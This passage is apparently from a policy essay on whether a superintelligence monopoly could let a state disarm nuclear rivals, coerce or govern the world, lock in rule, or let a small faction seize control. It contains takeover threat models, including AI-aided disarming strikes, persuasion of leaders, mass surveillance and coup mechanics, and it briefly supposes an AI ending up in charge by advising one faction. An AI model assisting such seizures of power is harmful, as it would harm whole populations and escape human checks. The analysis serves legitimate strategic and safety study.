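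Hendrycks and colleagues offer a broader list of possible superweapons. An AI-designed cyberweapon could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure, which would give the attacker a huge advantage even if the country's nuclear weapons were unaffected. Other inventions could threaten those weapons by making submarines detectable, locating every mobile launcher or stopping every missile. AI could also thoroughly deceive an enemy about what was happening. They add that superintelligence would speed up all military invention, so it may produce superweapons that no one can foresee today.

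A more recent paper, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can afford to build more missiles than the defender can stop. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million for a missile, the defender has the advantage. The same savings would pay for satellites and underwater drones to track the rival's forces.

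Pimpale expects AI to cut military costs about tenfold by the mid-2030s, because much of the expense is design, testing and paperwork. But the evidence doesn't support that large a cut. Research and administration make up between 50% and 70% of spending at the two rocket companies he examines. Even if AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only to between 30% and 50% of current levels, and his interceptor example needs a hundredfold reduction. He argues that AI would also make parts cheaper and replace some of the office work in manufacturing. A superintelligence that ran robot factories could save still more, but it would have to build the factories first.

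### What a defender could do

Fearon argues that countermeasures would preserve mutual vulnerability, even if the defender had no AGI.

He points out that destroying a large nuclear force would require thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work exactly as planned, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. A defender could make it harder with decoys. If submarines became easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies can't follow. Winter-Levy adds that a defender could jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

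Mobile launchers have some cheap protections, such as the netting over roads and fake trucks that Lalwani mentions. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains that an attacker who finds a launcher must still send its position to a weapon, and the weapon must arrive before the launcher has moved. He also doubts that underwater drones could follow enough submarines, because the drones would need much better batteries and smaller electronics. But Horowitz deliberately discusses specific uses of AI and sets AGI aside, and a superintelligence might well design the better batteries.

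Fearon recommends keeping command-system computers off outside networks and sending orders in codes that both ends hold on paper. A cyberattack might still get through, but it would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would also have to destroy them or overthrow the government before they worked again. Repeated intrusions are also risky because the defender might notice them and mistake them for the start of a nuclear attack.

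Missile defence is less likely to work. It would have to tell real warheads from decoys while they travelled at 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy says that the United States might spend $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors, so a state could undo some of the savings that Pimpale expects by adding decoys to its missiles. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, and Fearon notes that states could try to smuggle weapons in.

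AI could also help the defender. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that underwater drones could imitate the sound of a submarine and that software could add false images to an enemy's satellite pictures. It therefore predicts that neither side would lead for long in the contest between hiding and finding. That is plausible when both sides have similar AI. During a monopoly, only the attacker would have superintelligence, which might learn to recognise every decoy that human engineers could design.

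Fearon's argument does not require the decoys to be perfect. They only have to leave the attacker unsure whether it has found everything.

### How reliable the attack would have to be

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 Russia had about 4,300 warheads in its military stockpile, China about 600 and North Korea about 50. China was adding about 100 a year, so it probably has more now.

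If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 600 warheads, and each attempt were independent, six warheads would survive on average. The chance that none survived would be 0.99^600, or about 0.24%. To have an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.88% chance of destroying each one.

Missile defence makes a large difference. If it stops 90% of the surviving warheads, each of the original 600 has only a 0.1% chance of landing, and the chance that none lands is 0.999^600, or about 55%. The table shows the same calculation for the other two arsenals.

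| Warheads | Average number that survive at 99% | Chance that none survives at 99% | Chance that none lands if defence stops 90% of survivors | Reliability needed for an even chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 61% | 95% | 98.6% |
| 600 | 6 | 0.24% | 55% | 99.88% |
| 4,300 | 43 | practically zero | 1.4% | 99.98% |

An attack that might work against North Korea would almost certainly fail against Russia.

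But warheads on the same truck or submarine would usually survive or be destroyed together. If the 600 warheads sat on 100 trucks and submarines, six on each, and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each vehicle, six warheads would still survive on average. The chance that none survived, however, would be 37%, because the attacker would need 100 successes instead of 600.

A weakness that all the weapons share could help the attacker even more. Suppose the attacker has a 50% chance of finding a way to disable the entire arsenal at once, and otherwise has a 98% chance of destroying each warhead. Each warhead's overall chance of destruction is still 99%, but the chance that none survives is now 50%. In the other half of cases, about 12 survive. Nuclear states guard against shared weaknesses by building different kinds of weapons and running their command systems on different software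 and radio frequencies.

The attacker's own plan may also contain a shared weakness. Suppose its superintelligence calculates that it has a 99.99% chance of destroying each warhead, which would give it a 94% chance of destroying them all. If there is a 10% chance that decoys have fooled its sensors and some real warheads will survive as a result, the true chance of complete success is about 85%. More computing power won't necessarily reveal the mistake, and the attacker can't hold a trial run. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

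An attacker might accept less than complete success. Many academics think victory would be meaningless if the attacker lost even as many cities as a tenth of the enemy's arsenal could destroy. But American policy has long been to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

Being able to limit the damage would also help a state that never attacked. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the dispute may win even if it is weaker. Suppose a dispute is worth 50 to the rival and 10 to the leading state, and each would lose 100 in a nuclear war. The rival will accept a risk of up to 50% and the leading state only 10%, so the rival wins. If a partial first strike and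 missile defence would cut the leading state's loss to 15, it will accept a risk of up to 67% and can outbid the rival.

The leading state could therefore gain a lot of influence long before it could completely disarm any rival. Fearon accepts that AGI might make a first strike somewhat more effective, but he expects the rival to respond by better protecting its weapons. If the rival succeeds, the leading state again has more to lose, so it can no longer bid as high.

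### Weapons that nobody has thought of

All these countermeasures are meant to work against weapons that people can already imagine. In 1900, an admiral could have explained how to defend a port against any ship then afloat, but those defenses would not have helped against an atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce "completely new paradigms", and gives the example of a way to deactivate every nuclear weapon from a distance. If he is right, nobody can show that nuclear deterrence is safe by listing today's technologies and their weaknesses.

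Fearon calls this kind of argument "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If AGI can do anything physics allows, he says, there are endless possible threats and no way to prepare for them. The only rational policy would be to destroy AGI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to get such powers first would make little sense, because people couldn't trust even their own government with them.

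This is a reasonable objection to basing policy on unlimited possibilities, but it doesn't show that the weapons are impossible. A threat may be real even if nobody can plan for it. Fearon's point about trusting one's own government is a reason not to build such a system, but it also has no bearing on what the system could do.

Fearon's argument is stronger when he looks for limits that would apply to any intelligence. If a general chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the choice before the general gives the order. Nor can an AI predict the outcome of a complicated crisis years ahead, because it can't get all the information it would need. He also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from many sensors to find every weapon may be too hard for any computer.

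An attacker may be able to work around these limits. It doesn't have to predict the coin toss if it has enough drones to watch both routes. A problem that is too hard to solve in every case can still be solved, or nearly solved, in the cases that matter. Winter-Levy considers the technical problems very hard but says he might not go as far as Geist.

An unforeseen weapon would still have to work the first time, against every nuclear rival, without a realistic test. The leading state would also have to trust the weapon enough to risk its own cities. These requirements make a disarming strike less likely but do not rule it out, and nobody has a sound basis for assigning it a numerical probability.

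### Whether rivals would have time to respond

Fearon's countermeasures work only if rivals put them in place before the attacker is ready. Winter-Levy says that the outcome depends on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast other states adapt. If the advantage develops faster than they adapt, rivals may be vulnerable for a time.

In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suppose that AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made advances that would have taken a century at the old pace. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class submarines, and before the last one goes on its first patrol, sensors would be about 50 years ahead of what planners expected at the end of its service life. Pruet and colleagues present this as an illustration and not a forecast,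 and say that nobody has a sound way to project how much AI will speed up science.

A rival would probably see the leading state building thousands of satellites or interceptors and have time to respond. It could cover its roads with netting to hide its launchers much faster than the leading state could build a global network of sensors. Better analysis of data the leading state already collects would be harder to notice. If a superintelligence could find launchers in existing satellite feeds, the rival might not learn that they were no longer hidden.

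A six-month monopoly is long enough for that kind of surprise, but probably too short to build the missile defence needed to intercept any missiles that survived the first strike. The leading state's armed forces would also need time to test the system and learn to trust it.

A rival that expected to lose its nuclear weapons might act before losing them. Horowitz warns that states with less confidence in their ability to retaliate will take greater risks, such as giving local commanders permission to launch or preparing to fire as soon as they receive warning of an attack. A rival could also attack the leading state's data centres. Each of these responses makes a disarming strike harder and an accidental nuclear war more likely.

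### Routes that leave the weapons alone

A state with superintelligence might not need to disarm its rivals, because it could try to get what it wanted in ways that would not provoke a nuclear strike.

The leading state could start with the countries that have no nuclear weapons, which is most of the world. With far better conventional forces, it could threaten any of them that lacked a nuclear-armed ally, and even an ally might hesitate to risk its own cities. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or some marginal territory from a country that has them. A nuclear power is very likely to defend its capital with nuclear threats but much less likely to do so over a few uninhabited islands. The leading state could therefore make a series of small gains, each too minor to justify a nuclear war. The rival would have to refuse further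 losses at some point, but neither side could be sure when.

Deterrence works against an open cyberattack that wrecks a country's power grid and water supply, because the victim could respond as it would to a bombing. It is much weaker against cyberattacks that are small or hard to trace. A government can't threaten to punish an attacker it can't identify, and it won't start a nuclear war over a week of failed bank payments. Cyberattacks could also make conventional forces much more effective. Fearon says a state that could shut down an enemy's military communications while protecting its own would have a large advantage, at least for a short time, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic. A nuclear-armed victim could still threaten to use its nuclear weapons if the attacking army approached its capital.

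Aschenbrenner suggests that drone swarms could threaten every enemy leader and official, and their families, with instant death. A leader under such a threat could still deter an attack by ordering the armed forces to retaliate if he was killed. Britain's letters of last resort and Russia's Perimeter system exist so that killing the leader would not prevent retaliation.

Deterrence protects least against persuasion. If a superintelligence convinced a country's leaders or voters to accept its controller's terms, there would be no attack to punish, and the people who could order retaliation would no longer want to. Fearon admits that he has no countermeasure if AGI can brainwash or extort a country's leaders. He considers it fanciful that AGI could quickly make huge majorities believe whatever its controller wanted, and expects propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead. But a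 superintelligence wouldn't have to win over a whole population. In a dictatorship, persuading the dictator and a few advisers might be enough. In a democracy, division alone could keep the government from responding to a threat until it was too late.

The leading state could bribe a rival's rulers without any unusual power over people's minds. It could offer them money, new medical treatments and a guarantee of their personal safety in return for accepting inspections and giving up their nuclear weapons. The rival can refuse such an offer but can't deter it, because it isn't an attack.

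While the rival kept some of its weapons, it could back out of the deal, so the leading state would still depend on its consent. The leading state could impose new terms after the rival gave them all up. Any government that received such an offer would remember that Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia and other countries, and that Russia invaded it 20 years later.

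## Whether a state would use the advantage, and how it could rule

A state that could disarm its rivals might choose not to. The closest precedent is the American atomic monopoly, which lasted from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. During those four years the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union and gained little by threatening Stalin.

### What the atomic monopoly achieved

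The United States had surprisingly few bombs during its nuclear monopoly. The table lists declassified figures for the American stockpile alongside some Soviet actions in the same years.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Kept its armies in Eastern Europe |
| 1946 | 9 | Withdrew from northern Iran and opposed the American plan for international control of atomic energy |
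| 1947 | 13 | Made Poland and Czechoslovakia stay out of the Marshall Plan |
| 1948 | 50 | Backed the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin |
| 1949 | 170 | Lifted the blockade and tested its own bomb |

The Soviet withdrawal from Iran is the best candidate for a success. President Truman later claimed that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one, and Iran had also promised the Soviet Union an oil concession. During the Berlin blockade, the United States sent B-29s, the type of bomber used on Hiroshima, to Britain, but these planes couldn't carry atomic bombs. Stalin kept up the blockade for about ten more months and lifted it only after an airlift had kept the city supplied.

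In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found a similar pattern over a much longer period. When states used threats to get something from another state, such as territory or a change of policy, nuclear-armed states succeeded no more often than others. A nuclear threat is easy to believe when a country's survival is at stake, but much harder to believe when the country merely wants something, because carrying out the threat would hurt it far more than the gain would help. Stalin, for example, could be fairly sure that Truman wouldn't destroy Moscow over West Berlin.

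A state with superintelligence could make smaller threats than atomic ones. It might shut down one ministry's computers for a day and then for a week, and the victim would have good reason to expect worse. The failure of atomic threats is therefore weak evidence that these threats would fail.

The United States also had too few bombs to win a war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a series of American war plans that relied on an early atomic attack on Soviet industry. Under the first, Pincher, the country would also mobilise for an invasion in case bombing wasn't enough. A study released by the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1949 estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but wouldn't break the population's will to fight, and might strengthen it. A year earlier, the United States had fewer than 70 bombs.

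Some officers and officials wanted to be ready to attack first anyway. In 1947, the board that evaluated America's atomic tests at Bikini recommended preparing to strike before an enemy could do serious damage, and the Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider it. Public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, said the country should be willing to start "a war to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the head of the Air Force removed him from his post. Truman later wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

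The United States also offered to give up its monopoly in exchange for international control. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international agency would have controlled uranium mining and atomic technology everywhere, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. America would have given up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first, and it expected to lose every vote that mattered. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* notes that the voting balance would have secured American dominance for a generation, so Stalin had reason to see the plan as a way to make the monopoly permanent.

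### Which reasons for restraint would remain

*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report by a University of Maryland author for the Pentagon's internal think tank, the Office of Net Assessment, discusses several explanations for why America never exploited its nuclear monopoly. One is the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler. According to the report, the most important was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars.

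That aversion was to starting a war more than to killing civilians. American bombers had burned much of Tokyo and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but Japan had attacked first. Gentile shows that advocates of preventive war got around the aversion by redefining what counted as an attack. A report written mainly by Anderson claimed that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended for America's eventual destruction. A government could make the same claim about a foreign AI project.

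An attack that killed no one would also face less moral resistance. According to pimpale, Eisenhower balked at a preventive war because of the expected death toll, and said there weren't enough bulldozers "to scrape the bodies off the streets". That objection would disappear if a superintelligence could disable a country's weapons without killing anyone. Public opinion might also restrain the government less, especially if people learned of the attack only after it had succeeded.

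Superintelligence could also end the shortage of weapons, given time to build factories. It would reduce uncertainty about the outcome but not eliminate it, since nobody could rehearse the attack. The modern equivalent of America's fear that the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe is the fear that some nuclear weapons might survive a first strike. A state that couldn't destroy them all would still have a very good reason to hold back.

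The leading state would be under more pressure to act quickly than Truman was. In 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, so American leaders believed they had years to decide. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found in *A Wasting Asset* (1988) that talk of preventive war was surprisingly widespread in Washington through 1954, as officials saw their superiority shrinking. A government that expected to lose its monopoly within six months would face that pressure from the start. pimpale argues that a state willing to use a decisive advantage would take the first workable opportunity, because waiting gives rivals time to catch up.

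During the atomic monopoly, victory would have been bloody and uncertain, so the colonisation of Africa is better evidence of what states do when conquest is easy. In 1898, at the Battle of Omdurman in Sudan, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 men and lost about 50. European states controlled roughly a tenth of Africa in 1870 and nine-tenths by 1914. Attitudes to conquest have changed a great deal since then, but conquest has also become harder, so it is unclear how much of the recent restraint would survive if it became easy again.

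### Why people hesitate where an AI might not

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that people with a decisive strategic advantage would be less likely to use it than an AI with its own goals would be, partly because people usually value additional resources less the more they already have. Dialogue Review's summary of his argument gives the example that people are wary of betting everything they own on an even chance of doubling it.

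Suppose a state has a quarter of the world's resources and can gamble them to win the rest. If it valued resources in proportion to their quantity, it would take the gamble whenever its chance of success was above 25%. If it valued four times the resources only twice as much, it would want a chance above 50%. A participant in KatjaGrace's reading group thought that the United States would have refused an even gamble between world domination and destruction, but that an AI seeking the resources of space might accept.

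Bostrom gave other reasons a state might not use its advantage. People feel bound by moral rules and the duties of their office. They know that revolutions often disappoint the revolutionaries. Members of a group that seizes power have to worry that a smaller group among them will then seize it from the rest. And conquest is expensive.

A superintelligence under human control would combine the controller's motives with an AI's abilities. The controller would still have scruples, untrustworthy colleagues and little to gain from conquering another continent. But the AI would make an attack cheaper and its result easier to predict, so fear of failure would be much less of a deterrent. In the example above, a state willing to attack with a 50% chance of success would also attack with a 99% chance. The decision would then depend mostly on what the controller wants, which could change with the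 next election.

The controller could also give an instruction that leaves out the restraint he would normally show. If a president asked an obedient system for a plan to bring the chance of a foreign attack below 1%, it might suggest better defences. If he asked it to make that chance as small as possible, it might suggest disarming every other country, because that could be the best way to do what he asked.

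Fear may be a stronger motive than greed for using the advantage. Delaney notes that the United States might accept a greater risk of war to gain dominance if it behaves as "offensive realism" predicts. According to this theory of international relations, states seek as much power as they can get because they can never be sure what other states intend. For a government that believed this, worry about what the second state to get superintelligence might do would be reason enough to seek dominance, even if it didn't want an empire.

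### How a limited aim could grow

The leading state might want only to stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. pimpale credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, with the term "pivotal act" for using an obedient AI to halt all competing projects. Despite the word "act", the state would have to keep stopping them, because people would still know that superintelligence was possible and many would have a strong reason to build it.

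Preventing others from building a superintelligence would probably get harder every year. Suppose that building one takes 100,000 chips today and that better algorithms halve the number each year. Ten years later it would take about 98. Inspectors who could once look for giant data centres would have to search office buildings. In Katja Grace's reading group, one participant pointed out that a country secretly building nuclear weapons needs reactors and fissile material, while a country that wanted to leave a shared AI project might only have to steal some thumb drives.

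Another participant doubted that the leader could ever remove every small, hidden AI from the world. The reply was that it wouldn't have to, because it could tolerate other systems and keep any of them from becoming too powerful, for example by limiting how much computing power each could use. This is more practical than searching for every copy, but the leading state would still have to know who has computing power in every country and what they do with it.

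Governments that objected would try to keep inspectors out, and the leading state would then have to punish them or accept that its ban had failed. A nuclear-armed government could threaten war, which would give the leading state a reason to disarm it as well.

Something like this happened in Iraq. After the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and admit inspectors. Iraq obstructed them, the United States and Britain bombed it in 1998, and in 2003 an American-led coalition invaded and overthrew the government. The coalition found no stockpiles of the weapons it had come for. A demand for inspections had led to an occupation within 12 years, partly because Iraq couldn't convince its enemies that it no longer had the weapons.

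The Office of Net Assessment report attributes the peace of the Roman Empire to constant attacks on supposed threats until none remained. It also observes that preventing the spread of weapons means accepting some inequality among states. The existing nuclear treaties allow only five countries to have the bomb, but none of the five can give orders to the other four. A ban on rival superintelligences would exempt a single state, which would give orders to all the others.

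### What a promise would be worth

Aschenbrenner hopes to avoid most of this coercion with a deal. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he proposes that the United States approach China and other adversaries once it is clear that America will win the race. America would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept rules against its spread.

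The rival would have to decide whether to believe America's promise. Suppose it values the promised outcome at 100, complete subjugation at 0, and sabotaging the American project now, given the risks, at 40. It should accept only if it thinks the chance that America will keep its word is above 40%. If America doubles the value of the offer to 200, that threshold falls to 20%. But a more generous promise may also require America to give up more, which would give it a stronger reason to break its word.

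Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do before becoming dominant that would bind it afterwards, because the usual forms of international pressure would no longer work. He also points out that the United States has sometimes overthrown governments it saw as a challenge to its core interests, and China would know this history.

The United States has broken such promises before. In 1868, after losing a costly war over a trail through the northern plains, it signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there in 1874. By 1877 the army had defeated the Sioux, and Congress took the land. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the Sioux deserved compensation, so the promise eventually had some legal effect, but the ruling came a century late and awarded money instead of the land.

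The rival could insist on keeping a way to punish a broken promise. It might keep its nuclear weapons, station its own engineers in the American data centres, or share control of the system so that neither side could use it alone. Any of these might work, but only by making the leading state less dominant. To be believed, the leading state has to give up some of its advantage before it makes the offer. Aschenbrenner's plan instead delays the offer until that advantage is greatest.

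The built-in safeguard that Delaney mentions, which would stop the AI from helping to overthrow foreign governments, might let the promise survive a change of president. China would still have to verify that the safeguard was real, that the Americans couldn't remove it, and that no second system existed without it. That would require very intrusive access to the most secret project in the United States. China would also need the expertise to judge what it found, which is hard to acquire for a country that hasn't built such a system.

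The promise not to interfere also conflicts with the rest of the deal. By that time AI would probably run much of every country's economy and armed forces, so an inspector who could see what all the large computers were doing would see nearly everything. The leading state's promise would need an exception for enforcing the ban, and that state would decide when the exception applied.

It is easier to believe that the leader would share the benefits, because doing so could cost it so little. If superintelligence made the world a hundred times richer, the leader could give away 1% of the total and the recipients would have as much as the whole world has now. But the leader could stop giving at any time, so a country that relied on American AI for its medicine and electricity would hesitate to expel an inspector.

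### How many people it takes to rule

A state that went further and tried to govern the world itself would have trouble finding enough soldiers and police to keep order. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), James Quinlivan, a mathematician at RAND, found that Britain had needed about 20 for every 1,000 inhabitants in Malaya and Northern Ireland, where it faced armed resistance.

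At 20 security personnel per 1,000 residents, the United States would need 158 million personnel to rule the roughly 7.9 billion people who live outside it. That is nearly half of the American population, including children. The country has about 1.3 million active-duty troops, and all the world's armed forces together have about 20 million. If each person served one year in three abroad, the United States would need 474 million personnel, more people than it has.

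Quinlivan's ratio applies to places where many people are willing to fight. Peaceful populations need far fewer police, and the United States has between two and three per 1,000 residents. But a population that has just lost its independence may not stay peaceful.

Robots could remove the limit on numbers. Suppose a robot that could do a soldier's job cost $50,000. The 158 million robots would cost $7.9 trillion, about three times what the world spent on its armed forces in 2024. That is a lot of money, but a country whose economy had grown several times over could pay it. Robots don't get homesick, and voters at home don't mourn them. (They might also obey orders that soldiers would refuse.)

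AI could also reduce the number of guards needed by making surveillance much cheaper. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees for 16 million people, and at that ratio it would take around 44 million employees to watch 7.9 billion people. A person speaks about 16,000 words a day. If an AI could read a million words for 20 cents, it could read everything those 7.9 billion people said for about $9 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the United States now spends on intelligence. Collecting the words would be harder, since people can leave their phones at home or break the microphones. But an organised rebellion needs many people to communicate, and the system would have to catch only some of them.

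None of this would be ready during a six-month monopoly. The leading state couldn't build 158 million robots that quickly, or put microphones in countries that could still resist. It would first have to stop its rivals from catching up, and could then take decades to extend its control.

Even then, surveillance and robots would solve only part of the problem. In Malaya, Britain moved about half a million people into guarded villages and promised the country independence, and the promise helped take away the rebels' support. A conqueror that meant to stay forever couldn't promise independence.

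### Local allies

Empires have usually avoided Quinlivan's problem by having local people do most of the policing and administration. In the 1930s, Britain had around 60,000 of its own troops in India, which had about 350 million inhabitants. At that ratio, ruling 7.9 billion people would take about 1.35 million troops, close to the number America has now. Britain could manage with so few because it relied on Indian soldiers, police, clerks and princes.

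Writers on AI use the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as examples more than any others. In Katja Grace's reading group, one participant called them a case of decisive strategic advantage, arguing that Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men, and that two such victories could hardly be luck. Other participants objected that European diseases did much of the damage, that the Spaniards took rulers hostage, and that the empires' local enemies joined the Spaniards in large numbers.

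The objections are right about the history. Steel swords and horses would not have been enough for Cortés or Pizarro without other advantages. Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and entered the Aztec capital peacefully, but in 1520 its inhabitants drove him out and killed hundreds of his men. When he besieged the city the next year, he had Spanish reinforcements and tens of thousands of local allies, above all from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. By then smallpox had killed a large part of the population. Pizarro arrived in Peru just as the Incas were finishing a civil war.

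Kokotajlo replied in the same discussion that an AI would have local help too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions in which the AI advised one side and somehow ended up in charge. This is a good answer, and it applies equally to a state that controls the AI. Most countries have an opposition, a restless province or a hostile neighbour. A superintelligence could find out what each wanted and offer it, and unlike Cortés, it wouldn't need interpreters to learn the local politics.

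The comparison is also weaker because the Aztecs had never heard of Spain, while every government today knows how those alliances ended. One participant said that Cortés's allies had wrongly expected to keep their favoured position afterwards. Like China, a faction that received a similar offer from the leading state would be trusting a partner that would soon stop needing it. Some would accept anyway, because they hated their present rulers more or feared that someone else would accept first.

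The conquests also continued long after the famous battles. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532, but an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572. The Spaniards could wait because the Incas had no way to catch up with European industry. If a modern state left even one capable rival with enough chips, that rival might catch up in less than 40 years.

Local governments could serve the leading state without their countries becoming colonies. During the Cold War, Finland kept its elections and its market economy but avoided any foreign policy that would alarm the Soviet Union. The Office of Net Assessment report suggests that Roosevelt and his advisers wanted a similar arrangement for all of Eastern Europe, and that the Cold War followed when Stalin imposed communism there instead. According to the report, other countries are more likely to tolerate a dominant power that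 doesn't remake their societies.

Ruling the world this way would take relatively few people. If 12,000 data centres were large enough to matter and each had ten resident inspectors, the leading state would need 120,000 people, fewer than the United States had in Iraq at the height of the occupation. It would need robots and missiles only for governments that refused inspection. It would give up deciding how people in other countries live, but it might not care much about that.

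### Whether such rule could last forever

Every past empire has ended. Leaders die and their successors want different things, officials stop following the original plan, and foreign rivals catch up. If an empire has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has an even chance of lasting 69 years, which is how long the Soviet Union lasted. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need an annual risk below one in 1.4 million.

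Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could make such stability possible. In their view, an institution run by AI systems could pursue the same goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. It would need enough power to defend itself against any outside threat, and a state that had halted everyone else's AI would come close to having that much power.

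An AI system doesn't die, and its owners can store an exact copy. If the systems in charge seemed to have drifted from their original goals, the institution could start up the original and consult it. To guard against damage, the institution could keep 11 copies, compare them once a year and repair any that differed from the majority. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of damage every year, the original would be lost only if at least six copies were damaged in the same year, which would happen about once in two billion years.

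This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. All 11 would share any flaw in the design, including any weakness that a rebel or disloyal engineer had put there. Copying the original instructions perfectly also doesn't make them wise. An order to protect "citizens" gives little guidance about whom to protect in a society where people can copy their own minds, and the stored system might answer that question confidently and badly for a very long time.

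People would also have to choose this arrangement. A ruler who wanted his settlement to last a million years would have to prevent his successors, and probably himself, from changing it, since anyone who can amend it can be persuaded or forced to do so. Most rulers like being able to change their decisions, but an old ruler who distrusted his heirs or a government that expected to lose the next election might prefer a system that nobody could change.

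If people kept the power to amend the system, its rule would last only as long as they agreed to keep it. The software might run for millions of years, but whoever was in charge could change its instructions.

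## How a small group could take control of the state's superintelligence

The people who could change those instructions might not be acting for the state. In 1919 the German sociologist Max Weber defined the modern state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force within a territory. Anyone else may use force only if the state's law permits it, as when a shop hires guards. Weber also described the modern state as working through impersonal offices. For example, a tax inspector has power over taxpayers because she holds a post created by law. She can't sell the post or leave it to her son, and she loses the power when she retires.

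The government of the day consists of the politicians who currently run the state. When they lose an election, the state keeps its army, debts and treaties. The state is also distinct from its population, since most citizens never give an order in its name. A faction is a group within the state, or within a company that works for it, that pursues its own ends rather than the institution's. A president and his closest aides can be a faction, and so can a few generals.

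A state acts through people, so it controls a superintelligence only in the sense that certain people can give the system orders and the law specifies who those people should be. Whoever the superintelligence obeys in practice controls it, whether or not they have the legal right to.

An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, but other people have to carry it out. James Schlesinger, defence secretary during Richard Nixon's last days in office in 1974, later said he had told commanders at the time to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. He probably lacked the legal authority to do this. His precaution could work only because the commanders were people who might hesitate, and an AI built to obey the president would have acted without checking with Schlesinger.

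A faction that seized the superintelligence would probably still call itself the state. It would keep the flag, the ministries and the seat at the United Nations, so foreigners might not notice the change at first.

### What stops coups today

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups. In a military coup, officers use their troops to replace the government. In an executive coup, a leader already in office removes the checks on his power one by one, for instance by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson's main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but had become authoritarian by 2020.

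Davidson bases his account of military coups on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Singh argues that officers mostly want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so what they do depends on what they expect other officers to do.

Suppose an officer rates the harm of being on the losing side at 10, whichever side that is. His own choice will barely affect who wins, so it hardly matters which side he prefers. He does best to join the coup if he thinks it has more than a 50% chance of success. If he would also feel guilt that he rates at 4 for breaking his oath, he will join only if he thinks the chance is above 70%. If he rates the guilt above 10, he will refuse even if he is certain the coup will succeed.

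Every other officer faces the same choice, so a coup can succeed because officers expect it to. That is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. According to Davidson, another common tactic is to gather the senior commanders, tell them they have all agreed to the coup, and wait for someone to object. If nobody does, each commander concludes that the others support it. A tenth of the army can defeat the rest in this way if the rest don't know they agree with one another.

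The same mechanism can defeat a coup. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership detained Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that they had taken over, and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin defied them in public, some troops changed sides, and special forces declined to storm the parliament building. The coup collapsed within three days.

Plotters also need so many accomplices that secrecy is difficult. If each person who knows about a plot independently has a 1% chance of giving it away, a plot known to 200 people has about a 13% chance of staying secret. If only ten people know, the chance is about 90%.

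Even after a successful coup, the new rulers depend on everybody else. Soldiers have families and neighbours, and a country runs badly if its civil servants and workers won't cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back to a more democratic one because of widespread discontent.

### How AI could replace the accomplices

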